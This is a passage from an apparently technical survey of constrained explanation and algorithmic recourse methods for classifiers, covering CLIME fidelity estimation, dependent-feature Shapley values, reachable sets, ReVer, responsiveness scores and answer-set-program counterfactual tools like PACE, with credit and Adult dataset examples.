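- A client has had no earlier contact if and only if the outcome of the last contact is unknown.
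- A student is unmarried and under 35.
- A client with an administrative job has a secondary education.

The first two follow from how the bank keeps its records. The other two are generalisations with exceptions, since some students are married and some administrators have degrees. CLIME treats all four as absolute, so it never tests how the model handles a married student.

For one randomly chosen client, the five most important features were as follows.

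| Without constraints | With the four constraints |
|---|---|
| Length of the call | Length of the call |
| Housing loan | Time since last contact |
| Number of earlier contacts | Housing loan |
| Outcome of last contact | Number of contacts in this campaign |
| Time since last contact | Personal loan |

Features about earlier contacts take three of the five places without constraints but only one with them, which leaves room for two other features. This is expected for a client with no earlier contact, because the three features then carry the same information, and once the linear model includes one of them, the others add nothing.

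Shrotri and colleagues point out that the user can't yet judge the quality of either list. The second looks better because it is less repetitive, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Even a linear model fitted only to possible clients can approximate the original model badly, so the user also needs to know the fidelity.

### Estimating fidelity with a guaranteed error

LIME's fidelity is usually measured on a sample whose size someone chose by rule of thumb. Shrotri and colleagues define true fidelity over the whole set $U$ of allowed inputs:

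$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } U \text{ that } f \text{ and } g \text{ put in the same class}}{\text{number of inputs in } U}$$

$U$ is usually far too large to go through, so CLIME estimates $\rho$ from a sample. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the estimate $\hat\rho$ satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\rho \le \hat\rho \le (1+\varepsilon)\rho\bigr] \ge 1-\delta.$$

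If both are 0.05 and the true fidelity is 0.90, the estimate will lie between 0.855 and 0.945 at least 95% of the time.

Guaranteeing a small relative error takes many samples when fidelity is low. But a user who would reject any explanation with fidelity below 0.5 doesn't need to know whether it is 0.2 or 0.3. CLIME therefore lets the user set a threshold and first checks whether fidelity meets it. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same tolerances, this check needs about 1,120 inputs, regardless of the number of features. CLIME computes the full estimate only if the explanation passes.

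Shrotri and colleagues tested this procedure against ApproxMC, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. On 150 problems based on explanations of binarised neural networks, CLIME's procedure was 7.5 times faster on average and gave the same guarantee. ApproxMC also needs the whole model as a formula, so it can't be used with most large models.

For the bank client, fidelity was 0.91 without constraints and 0.90 with them, so Shrotri and colleagues treat the two lists as equally good. This comparison may overrate the unconstrained list. If each list was scored on the inputs allowed when it was made, as the definition implies, the 0.91 includes agreement about clients who cannot exist. Scoring both lists only on possible clients would be a fairer test.

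### Narrowing the region

Shrotri and colleagues suggest that a user who finds a fidelity of 0.90 too low should add constraints until a linear model fits well. They tested this with ten random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on each of two datasets, averaging the results of 100 explanations per forest.

| Dataset | Allowed inputs | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | All combinations | 0.90 |
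| Bank | Those that meet the four constraints | 0.89 |
| Bank | As above, with no earlier contact | 0.98 |
| Adult | Men without a college degree | 0.68 |
| Adult | As above, with capital gains and losses unknown | 0.98 |

The four constraints did not raise fidelity. The gains came from using constraints to focus on a smaller group rather than to rule out impossible inputs.

Narrowing the inputs also changes the question that the explanation answers. Among clients with no earlier contact, the three features about earlier contacts are fixed, so they cannot appear in the explanation. The most common features were age, the means of contact, the length of the call, a personal loan and the month. This is useful to someone who wants to know what distinguishes these clients from one another. But if the main reason the model predicts that a client won't subscribe is that the bank has never contacted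 them before, the narrower explanation leaves that reason out.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a model gives 98% of a group the same prediction, a surrogate that always makes that prediction has a fidelity of 0.98 but explains nothing. This could account for part of the improvement on the Adult data, because a model is likely to class most men with no degree and no recorded capital gains as lower earners. Before trusting a high fidelity score, a user should compare it with the share of the most common prediction.

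Another option is to keep the region and replace the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a surrogate made of several connected linear pieces and draws its samples closer to the original input. The surrogate's error was consistently lower than LIME's across the datasets and classifiers tested. However, its explanations no longer consist of one score per feature.

CLIME can also help detect models built to mislead explainers. Shrotri and colleagues restricted sampling to inputs that differed in a few features from records similar to the one being explained. With this constraint, CLIME often revealed the model's reliance on a sensitive feature, which LIME missed every time.

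### Allowed inputs are not equally common

CLIME gives every allowed combination the same probability, but some combinations are more common among real people than others. A 20-year-old with a doctorate and a large capital gain breaks none of the rules above, so CLIME is as likely to sample that person as a far more typical one. The training data may include no one like that, in which case the model is still extrapolating.

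Each group's share of the sample depends on how many combinations the rules allow for it. Suppose a dataset has 12 jobs, 3 marital statuses and 4 age groups, and students must be unmarried and in the youngest group. There are 132 combinations for people with other jobs and only 2 for students, so students make up 1.5% of the sample. If the youngest group is split into four, the counts become 231 and 8, and the students' share rises to 3.3% even though the number of students in the world has not changed.

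The fidelity estimate has the same problem. Most people in the Adult data have no capital gains, but uniform sampling gives people with gains at least as much weight as those without. The low figure of 0.68 may therefore be a poor measure of how well the explanations fit typical men without a degree. The guarantee covers the error of the estimate and holds even when the mix of inputs is unrealistic.

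Shrotri and colleagues note that CLIME could easily use weighted sampling instead. Someone would have to supply the weights, however. Weights for single features, such as the share of people with capital gains, are easy to find in the data. But they miss relationships between features that no hard rule can express, such as the tendency of income to rise with age. Capturing those requires an estimate of the full data distribution.

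### Shapley values when features depend on one another

The same choice arises in SHAP, which has to fill in the features whose values it treats as unknown. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) draw these values from an estimate of their distribution given the known features, rather than independently of them. They report much more accurate scores, but they measure accuracy against this conditional definition, which not everyone accepts because it can give credit to features the model does not use. In the earlier example, the model approves everyone except husbands. If 40% of people are husbands, an unmarried man's output of 1 is 0.4 above the average. Independent sampling gives all 0.4 to "not a husband". Conditional sampling gives 0.2 to "not a husband" and 0.2 to "not married", even though the model does not use the second feature,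 because either fact is enough to show that he will be approved.

Other methods add causal order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lets the user count causes before their effects. If marriage comes first, "not married" gets the full 0.4 and "not a husband" gets nothing, so the score describes what led to the decision in the world rather than which column the model uses. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures a feature's total effect, including any effect through other features. The *shapr* (2025) software offers both methods but needs at least a partial causal order from the user, while *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal relations from data.

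The closest counterpart to CLIME is RelShap (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), which uses hard rules from a database. In their example, a rejected loan applicant is 35, so the "life stage" column must be "middle". Kernel SHAP also evaluates 35 with "older", and ranks life stage as the most important feature. RelShap fills in only life stages that match the age, which puts age first and reduces the score for life stage to zero. In a test with a model that used only age on real inputs but behaved arbitrarily on impossible ones, 31.8% of the feature sets that Kernel SHAP evaluated broke the rule. The figure was 4.8% for conditional sampling and 0% for RelShap, the only method that always ranked age first. Lee and colleagues designed the model to make impossible inputs distort the explanations, so the test shows that RelShap avoids such inputs but not how often they mislead people in practice.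 They have not tested the explanations with users, and a false rule learned from a small dataset would distort the scores. By default, RelShap also ignores looser correlations when it draws features that the rules don't determine, so its inputs can still be very unusual.

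## Checking whether any possible change would reverse a decision

CLIME and RelShap exclude people who could not exist from an explanation, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from their scores what to do. A feature can score highly even if the applicant cannot change it or changing it would make no difference. Sometimes nothing the applicant can do would reverse the decision. Most counterfactual methods cannot establish this, because their searches can miss a change that would work.

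### Listing the actions open to a person

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, laid the groundwork for methods that can. They describe an action as a list of changes $a$, one for each feature, and collect all the actions open to a person with features $x$ in an action set $A(x)$. They then look for the cheapest action that leads to approval:

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a; x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=1,\quad a \in A(x).$$

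For linear models, integer programming can check whether any permitted change would reverse a decision. The user lists the permitted new values of each feature, and each value gets a yes-or-no variable and a cost. The solver picks one value per feature so that the changes, multiplied by the model's weights, raise the score enough to reverse the decision. One possible cost function uses percentiles, so that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has a higher cost than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

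The solver returns either the action that takes the least effort or a proof that no action exists. This took less than 0.1 seconds in the paper's experiments. The invented bank from earlier shows why a proof is possible. Even with the smallest loan that meets their needs, the rejected applicant is 5,000 points short. If their income can rise by at most 8,000 euros, they can gain at most 4,000 points, so no action would reverse the decision.

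This proof depends on the limit on income. Without one, a large enough raise would always make up the difference. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits so that an audit doesn't wrongly report that someone has no recourse. They use the cost function to identify absurd demands, such as a raise from $50,000 to $1 million.

By solving the problem repeatedly, they also produce a list of options that each change a different set of features. They suggest including this list in the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. However, the list can include unreasonable changes if the action set allows them. In one experiment, they fixed only age and number of dependents, and the changes listed for a 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

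### Every input a person can reach

In the bank example, each feature has its own limit, but the problem is harder when one feature cannot change without another. In a second invented example, a model scores applicants by subtracting their age from the number of years they have had their bank account, and approves scores of at least −25. A 30-year-old with a 3-year-old account scores 3 − 30 = −27. A method that treats the features separately will suggest waiting until the account is 5 years old, because 5 − 30 = −25. But the applicant will be 32 by then, so the score will still be 5 − 32 = −27.

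Waiting longer doesn't help either, because the applicant's age and the time they have held the account increase together, so the difference between them stays the same. That difference is the age at which they opened the account, and the score is its negative. The model approves people who opened their account by the age of 25, and this applicant opened theirs at 27.

The rule that age cannot fall would not prevent the mistake, since a 30-year-old with a 5-year account satisfies it. The missing rule is that age must rise by as much as the account length. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, combine such rules with limits on single features, mostly in the same linear form that REASONX uses. Together, the rules define the reachable set, which contains every input the person can get to:

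$$R(x) = \{\,x + a \;:\; a \in A(x)\,\}.$$

For the 30-year-old, the set contains (3, 30), (4, 31), (5, 32) and so on. If the highest possible age is 100, there are 71 such pairs. The model rejects all of them, which proves that the applicant has no recourse.

The general procedure is as follows:

1. A solver finds the smallest action that satisfies all the rules.
2. The program adds the resulting input to the set and forbids the solver from choosing that action again.
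3. It repeats these steps until the solver proves that no actions remain.
4. It runs the model on every input in the set.

If the model approves any of these inputs, the person has recourse. If the set is complete and the model rejects every input in it, they have none. If the program has to stop early without finding an approval, it gives no verdict.

The number of reachable inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. To save time, Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that no rule connects, build a reachable set for each group, and combine the results. If savings have four possible levels and no rule connects them to age or account length, the solver needs to find only 75 partial inputs (71 for age and account length, 4 for savings) instead of 284 complete ones.

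The procedure works for any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. The reachable set doesn't depend on the model, so a bank can reuse it after retraining. This is useful because a change that works for one model can fail for another that is equally accurate, as Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) point out in *ElliCE*.

Checking for recourse does not always require running the model. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and 100 of them have features that a rejected applicant could reach. Any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 100 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 100, so the applicant has recourse.

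A complete list of reachable inputs is possible only if every feature has a finite number of values, so Kothari and colleagues divide continuous features into intervals before training their models. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, avoid this by drawing reachable inputs at random. If the model rejects all of the inputs drawn, and there are more than $\log\alpha/\log(1-\tau)$ of them, they can conclude with an error probability of $\alpha$ that less than a share $\tau$ of reachable inputs lead to approval. For example, 299 rejections and no approvals give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of reachable inputs would succeed. This is weaker than a proof that no change would work, because an applicant needs only one successful change and could choose it deliberately.

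### How often other methods go wrong

Kothari and colleagues used complete reachable sets to check Ustun and colleagues' integer program, with rules for single features only, and DiCE on three credit datasets. The table shows the results for logistic regression as percentages of the people the model rejected.

| Dataset | No recourse exists | Integer program: impossible advice | Integer program: missed recourse | DiCE: impossible advice | DiCE: missed recourse |
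|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 40.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 4.7% |

With XGBoost and random forests, DiCE gave impossible advice to between 23.1% and 57.7% of rejected applicants.

Both methods can enforce rules about single features, so the impossible advice broke rules that connect several features. On the home equity data, the integer program suggested an action to 85.9% of rejected applicants, although only 77.8% had any recourse. Since 41.1% got impossible advice, fewer than half got advice they could follow. A method appears more helpful when it enforces fewer rules. When Kothari and colleagues also removed the rules about direction, such as "this can only increase", the program suggested an action to 99.9%.

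Rules that connect features can also create options. Waiting makes an applicant older, and some models favour older applicants, but a method that holds age fixed cannot consider this option. This may be why the integer program missed recourse for 1.3% of rejected applicants in German Credit.

Users can at least see when a method fails to find recourse. DiCE found none for 42.7% of the people rejected by XGBoost on the home equity data, though about half of them did have recourse. Its error message suggests trying different parameters, so the user knows that the search failed but not whether recourse exists. Impossible advice is worse because it looks like a success, and the 30-year-old could wait two years before discovering the mistake.

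### Groups in which nobody has recourse

With reachable sets, a developer checks one person at a time. Even after checking everyone in the training data, the developer can miss later applicants who cannot change their decision. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore developed ReVer, a method that finds whole regions in which nobody can change the decision, in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*. Each region is a box, meaning a range for each feature. In the account example, one box contains everyone aged 30 or over whose account is at most 4 years old.

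To prove that a box contains no one with recourse, ReVer uses Farkas' lemma. This theorem states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, gives the contradiction $0 \le -1$. Let $c$ be the account length and $g$ the age, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which they rise. Anyone in the box who could win approval would have to satisfy

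$$c \le 4,\qquad -g \le -30,\qquad a - b \le 0,\qquad -(c+a)+(g+b) \le 25.$$

The first two inequalities define the box, the third prevents the account's age from increasing by more than its owner's, and the fourth is the condition for approval. Adding all four leaves 0 on the left and 4 − 30 + 0 + 25 = −1 on the right, which is a contradiction. So nobody in the box can be approved, whether or not they appear in any dataset.

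ReVer searches for the box and the weights together and returns the largest box it can prove. The lemma applies only to continuous variables, but Lawless and colleagues prove that whole-number features need no special treatment under many common rules, including typical one-hot encodings and the link between account length and age.

They tested ReVer on logistic regression models, dividing people into groups by characteristics that cannot change, such as age and sex. For the home equity data, checking the people in the training set suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the 155 groups. Everyone actually had recourse in only 54.2%, so the check was wrong about 37.4% of groups. Testing 100 random inputs from each group reduced the error to 12.3%. On Give Me Some Credit, the training data gave the wrong answer for 12.0% of groups, and random inputs gave the wrong answer for none. ReVer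 took less than 5 seconds on average. These percentages count groups, and a check is wrong about a group if it misses even one possible combination of feature values without recourse, so they don't show how many real applicants the errors would affect.

Lawless and colleagues also examined a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania developed. It adds up points for 37 features to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, and a score below 5 counts as low risk. They held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including criminal history. ReVer found two groups that can never get a low-risk rating; one example is men aged 21 to 25. A 22-year-old man would not count as low risk even with the best possible record. He will eventually age out of the group, but that doesn't help him at sentencing. The audit needed only the scoring rules, so outsiders can run one even when the data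 are confidential.

ReVer works only for linear models, and boxes can be a clumsy way to describe who lacks recourse. On each of the three datasets tested, 100 boxes were not enough to cover everyone who lacked recourse.

### Attributions that name unhelpful features

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The paper proposes scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval, taking into account any changes that follow automatically in other features.

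In one example, a 24-year-old loan applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

They then checked lists of the four highest-scoring features from SHAP and LIME. For logistic regression, the table shows how many of these lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. Some people have no recourse and others need to change several features at once, so the first column gives the lowest figure that any method could achieve if it gave everyone a list.

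| Dataset | Lowest possible | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German Credit | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

The home equity figures look worse for SHAP than they are, because 59.0% of the rejected applicants had no single feature whose change would reverse the decision. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP named such a feature for just over half and LIME for fewer than one in five. On German Credit, SHAP never named one, although 74.2% of rejected applicants had at least one. Leaving out features that nobody can change improves the explanations, but changing many of the remaining features still would not reverse the decision.

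A list that only names helpful features, such as "credit utilisation" or "income", can mislead applicants. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% or below about 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval only by earning at least 581 less.

Responsiveness scores depend on the range of changes that count as possible. The applicant from the invented bank needs to raise their income from 40,000 to 54,000 if the loan stays the same. If 60,000 is the most they could earn, 30% of the possible raises are large enough, so income scores 0.30. If the limit is 1 million, the score is 0.99, although the applicant's situation is the same. Loose limits are safe for proving that someone has no recourse, but they make the scores too optimistic.

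The scores can also hide possible discrimination, as a REASONX query that fixes age can, because features that cannot change always score 0. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people who have no recourse and alert developers or regulators instead. This avoids giving false hope, but these applicants may have the best grounds for complaint. It would be better to tell them the reasons for the decision and that no change would have helped.

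### Who decides what is possible

All these results depend on someone's labels for which changes are possible. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) calls such labels "judgements about the world, not facts in the data". It treats doubtful features as changeable, so recourse may be harder than it reports. It also excludes a bankruptcy dataset from this analysis because there was no defensible way to label its 64 accounting ratios.

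Kothari and colleagues recommend that audits use only rules that apply to everyone and that nobody could dispute. Applicants also face other limits, such as illness or caring for a relative. Such an audit can therefore prove that some people have no recourse, but cannot show that everyone else does.

Even the paper's own rules are open to dispute. For German Credit, they fix the loan's size and duration and the applicant's job and housing, but allow any applicant to add a guarantor. Ustun and colleagues used a version of the same data and let applicants ask for less, for example $3,684 instead of $7,432. A fixed loan amount is a user requirement, since some applicants could manage with a smaller loan. Allowing smaller loans would either lower the share of people without recourse or leave it at 7.4%. But the rules are too generous for applicants who don't know anyone willing to act as guarantor.

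If the rules forbid a change that is possible, an applicant may give up on a loan they could have had. If the rules allow a change that is impossible, the applicant wastes time and money attempting it, and an auditor may approve a model that leaves some people no way to get a loan. Ustun and colleagues also warn that a change may win approval without improving the applicant's ability to repay, so the applicant could end up in default. Avoiding this requires knowing the causal effects of the change.

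When people disagree about the rules, *Responsiveness Verification* recommends repeating the test under each version. If an applicant has no recourse under any of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the result. Kothari and colleagues suggest keeping only the rules that everyone accepts. The test may then count changes as possible that a disputed rule would forbid, so a lender could exploit this approach by disputing any rule that counts against its model.

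*Responsiveness Verification* also removes one rule at a time to see how much the chance of approval rises. This test could help someone who gets "No answer" from REASONX and would otherwise have to find the responsible constraint by hand. It can fail when two rules each block the same change, because removing one leaves the other in place.

### Changing the model

If applicants have no recourse, the remaining option is to change the model. Accuracy alone doesn't prevent the problem. In an invented example from Kothari and colleagues, the most accurate model rejects all 42 people who are at least 60 and have applied before, which they cannot change, even though 15 of them would have repaid. A lender that never approves such people will not learn that some would have repaid, because it sees repayments only from the people it approves.

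Switching to a different model of similar accuracy can sometimes leave fewer people without recourse. On the home equity data, a random forest left 31.3% of the people it rejected without recourse, compared with 22.3% for an XGBoost model that was about as accurate. XGBoost doesn't always do better, so developers have to check the particular model they intend to use. Cheon and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the same figures as Kothari and colleagues for logistic regression and the random forest on these data, but 53.1% for XGBoost.

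Redefining a feature can also help. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card customers. The models had similar error rates, but only some gave everyone recourse. The researchers traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Nobody can undo a past default, but if the feature records only recent defaults, people can recover by waiting.

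*Counterfactual Training* repeatedly generates counterfactuals during training and compares each one with a real person from the desired class. It adjusts the model to score the real person higher and the counterfactual lower, so that unrealistic counterfactuals no longer change the decision. To protect a feature such as age, it sets the real person's age to the counterfactual's before comparing them. In a linear model, the comparison changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the two records differ on that feature. Because age no longer differs, the comparison leaves its weight unchanged, and the model comes to rely more on other features.

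When certain features had to stay fixed, the method reduced the average size of the change needed for a different decision by 18.5% across nine datasets. The results for the two credit datasets are harder to interpret because easier recourse did not coincide with less reliance on age. On Give Me Some Credit, the required change fell by 66%, but the model became more sensitive to age. On Default of Credit Card Clients, the model stopped responding to age, but the required change grew by 18%.

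The averages also cover only successful searches. With age fixed, the share of searches that found a counterfactual fell from 99% to 70% on the Adult data and from 100% to 74% on the credit card data. Longer searches would find more, so the experiments don't show whether the method leaves more or fewer people without recourse. Reachable sets could be used to answer this question for models with discrete features.

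The method accepts only rules about single features, so it cannot represent the link between age and account length. It also doesn't protect against proxies, as *Counterfactual Training* acknowledges. A model that ignored age and approved any account at least 5 years old would give the 30-year-old a loan after two years. If it required 20 years instead, it would still ignore age and offer recourse, but the applicant would have to wait until age 47.

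## Answer set programs for permitted changes and their consequences

Kothari and colleagues used an integer-programming solver to list the inputs a person can reach. Answer set programming (ASP) can produce such a list from logical rules, which suit categorical features such as occupation. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds every answer set, which is a set of conclusions that satisfies all the facts and rules and contains only conclusions the rules support.

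### A program of a few lines

The following program describes the changes open to a 40-year-old woman at level 9 of a 16-level education scale.

```
old(age, 40).   old(sex, female).   old(education, 9).

new(age, A) :- old(age, A).
new(sex, S) :- old(sex, S).
1 { new(education, N) : N = E-1..E+1 } 1 :- old(education, E).
```

The first line contains the facts. In the rules, ":-" means "if" and capital letters stand for any value, so the first rule reads "the new age is A if the old age was A". The last rule makes the solver pick exactly one new education level, at most one level above or below the old one. The program has three answer sets, in which the woman is still 40 and her education level is 8, 9 or 10. No line has to forbid other ages, because no rule produces them.

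A rule with nothing before the ":-" is a constraint, and the solver discards any answer set that meets its conditions. Level 8 makes no sense here, because people do not lose qualifications. One more line removes it:

```
:- old(education, E), new(education, N), N < E.
```

### Changing an input until the prediction flips

A counterfactual search also needs the classifier. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) puts the classifier and the rules for changing inputs into one program. Its classifier, trained on 14 days of records, predicts from the weather whether people will play tennis. For a hot, rainy day with normal humidity and a weak wind, it predicts that they will. The program changes one feature at a time until the prediction flips, and finds ten ways to do this, each in its own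 answer set.

Most of the ten answer sets include more feature changes than necessary. Bertossi and Reyes therefore add weak constraints, which an answer set may violate, and count each changed feature as a violation. The solver keeps only the answer sets with the fewest violations. This leaves one, in which humidity rises from normal to high and nothing else changes.

The program also computes a responsibility score for each original value, $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that must change along with it. Humidity scores 1. The outlook scores 1/2 because changing it from rain to sun reverses the prediction only if another feature, such as the wind, changes too.

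Domain knowledge takes one more line. If hot days in a region never have strong wind, the constraint is

```
:- ent(E, _, high, _, strong, tr).
```

The underscores stand for any outlook and any humidity. The label `tr` marks every input the program passes through, so the constraint excludes impossible days at intermediate steps as well as at the end.

In another region, temperature might determine humidity, with normal humidity on hot days and high humidity on cooler ones. Bertossi and Reyes remove direct changes to humidity and add rules that set it from the temperature. The simplest counterfactual is no longer allowed, because humidity can rise only if the day is cooler. On a cooler rainy day with high humidity and a weak wind, the classifier still predicts tennis.

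Users can query the answer sets without reading them all. A "brave" query tests whether something is true in at least one answer set, and a "cautious" query tests whether it is true in every one. A loan applicant could use a brave query to find out whether any counterfactual leaves their job unchanged, and a cautious query to find out whether all of them require a higher income.

Writing the classifier as logical rules is awkward even for this small example. The solver works with whole numbers, so Bertossi and Reyes had to round the probabilities to whole percentages. In *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, Bertossi (2020) points out that the programs can also call a model whose internal workings are not accessible.

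### PACE: rules propose and a neural network tests

PACE, a tool from July 2026, uses ASP only for the permitted changes and leaves the prediction to a neural network. In *PACE*, the case study uses five features of the Adult data. The rules are:

- Age and sex cannot change.
- Education can move one level up or down.
- Occupation can change only to one of a few listed neighbours.
- Weekly hours can rise or fall by 5 or 10, within a range of 1 to 80.

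The search starts with changes to a single feature. The ASP solver lists all the permitted ones, and the network classifies each resulting input. If any input gets a different prediction, PACE returns it. Otherwise, PACE moves on to changes in two features, and then three.

For example, a high-school graduate who works 40 hours a week in sales has 8 permitted changes that alter only one feature: 4 to hours, 2 to education and 2 to occupation. There are 20 ways to change two features and 16 ways to change all three, so the network evaluates at most 44 inputs.

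The researchers compared PACE with five other methods on 1,000 test cases. Three of the five were simplified versions of published methods, marked "-style" in the table. VCNet and C-CHVAE use neural networks that learn what realistic inputs look like.

| Method | Found a different prediction | Suggestions that obey the rules | Average number of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 1.24 |
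| VCNet-style | 32.5% | 45.2% | 1.37 |
| C-CHVAE-style | 53.1% | 17.1% | 1.53 |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 1.95 |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% | 1.67 |
| Wachter-style | 13.1% | 0.8% | 1.02 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of people who received a suggestion that both worked and obeyed the rules. This is 24% for PACE, about 15% for the VCNet-style method and 3% for DiCE. PACE found no suggestion for most people, but as with a complete reachable set, a failure means that no permitted change within PACE's limit on the number of features would have worked.

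### What the comparison measures

PACE was certain to score perfectly on obeying the rules, because the score measures compliance with its own rule set. *PACE* acknowledges this and reports a second test on 200 cases, in which random search also had to obey the rules and both methods could change at most two features. Random search found a change that altered the prediction in 29.5% of cases, the same rate as PACE, and ran slightly faster. PACE's advantage in the first test therefore came from the rules, which a much simpler search could have used just as well.

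Generating suggestions without regard to the rules and then discarding those that break them did somewhat worse, at 22.0%. Only 10.8% of the generated suggestions were permitted, so most of the work was wasted. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), which introduced DiCE, proposes this kind of filtering for causal constraints.

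A systematic search becomes more useful as the number of permitted inputs grows. The researchers loosened the rules in stages, which raised the average number of permitted inputs per person from 57 to 925. With at most 80 tries per person, random search fell behind the systematic search by up to 10 percentage points. It could probably have caught up with more tries, since running a small network on a few hundred inputs takes very little time.

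In the same experiment, an exhaustive search succeeded in 24.0% of cases under the original rules and in 82.7% under the loosest ones, so PACE's low validity is mostly due to how strict its rules are.

Some of the rules are hard to defend. A clerk can become an executive in one step, but no series of the listed job changes leads from cleaning or machine work to sales or office work. People do make such moves, so PACE may report that nothing would help a cleaner when a job in sales would. Other rules are too permissive. They let a person with a bachelor's degree drop to an associate degree, which is impossible, and they let someone gain a degree without getting older.

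In this study, a counterfactual is any change that alters the prediction. The test cases seem to include people the network already classed as high earners, so some of the 24% may have learned only how to be classed as lower earners.

The comparison with DiCE also depends on DiCE's settings. Mothilal and colleagues let users specify a range for each feature and choose which features may change. *PACE* mentions no such settings for DiCE and discusses it as an unconstrained method. One setting would have kept age and sex fixed. A range for hours can also depend on the person, as in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025), which sets limits around each patient's current values. Only the rules for education and occupation would have needed more work, because they concern categories.

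None of PACE's rules relates two features, so DiCE could have avoided many of the violations if given them. DiCE suggested impossible changes much less often when Kothari and colleagues supplied rules about single features. Their data and rules were different, but it seems that 95.8% of DiCE's suggestions broke PACE's rules because DiCE was run without them. C-DiCE, a version of DiCE from *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) that accepts both general and user-specific constraints, would also have been a suitable comparison.

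DiCE's validity of 74.2% is also unusually low. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports 96–99% on the Adult data with default settings. Using only five features may explain part of the gap, since it leaves fewer ways to change a prediction. The results for the simplified rivals are open to a similar doubt, because VCNet and C-CHVAE always found an example with a different prediction in a separate test on Adult in *FCx*.

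In one result that does not depend on the rules, the average distance from a suggestion to the five most similar people in the training data was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for unconstrained search. This supports the claim that PACE's suggestions are more realistic, but any method that makes small changes to a real person will tend to stay close to other real people, whether or not its rules are sensible.

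### Consequences of a change

PACE controls which features a person may change, but assumes that changing some leaves the others the same. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that advice based on this assumption can require larger changes than necessary or fail altogether. In its first example, a bank approves applicants if their salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. If savings stay the same, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000.

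But suppose people save 30 cents of each extra dollar they earn. An extra dollar of salary then adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, for a total of 2.5. A raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000 is enough, because a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000 give exactly 225,000.

Karimi and colleagues calculate such effects with a structural causal model, which has an equation for how each feature depends on its causes. Here the equation is

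$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + u,$$

where $u$ stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find $u$ from the current values: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value of 85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

They then look for the smallest action that leads to approval, counting only what the person does and not what follows from it. If these effects are ignored, the nearest counterfactual is to save $5,000 more at the same salary. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range, and by that measure the extra saving is about twice as large as the $10,000 raise.

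A linear constraint in a tool like REASONX captures only part of this. An equation that sets the rise in savings to 0.3 times any rise in salary would rule out saving $5,000 more at the same salary, which the applicant could do. The usual distance would also count the extra $3,000 in savings as another change the applicant has to make, although it follows from the raise.

Immediately after the raise, the applicant scores only 85,000 + 125,000 = 210,000, so an applicant who reapplies before saving the extra $3,000 will be rejected again.

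In the second example, a farming team learns that a rice field at a higher altitude would have a better predicted yield. But if each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the cooling may cancel the benefit and leave the prediction unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if the changed features do not affect any others.

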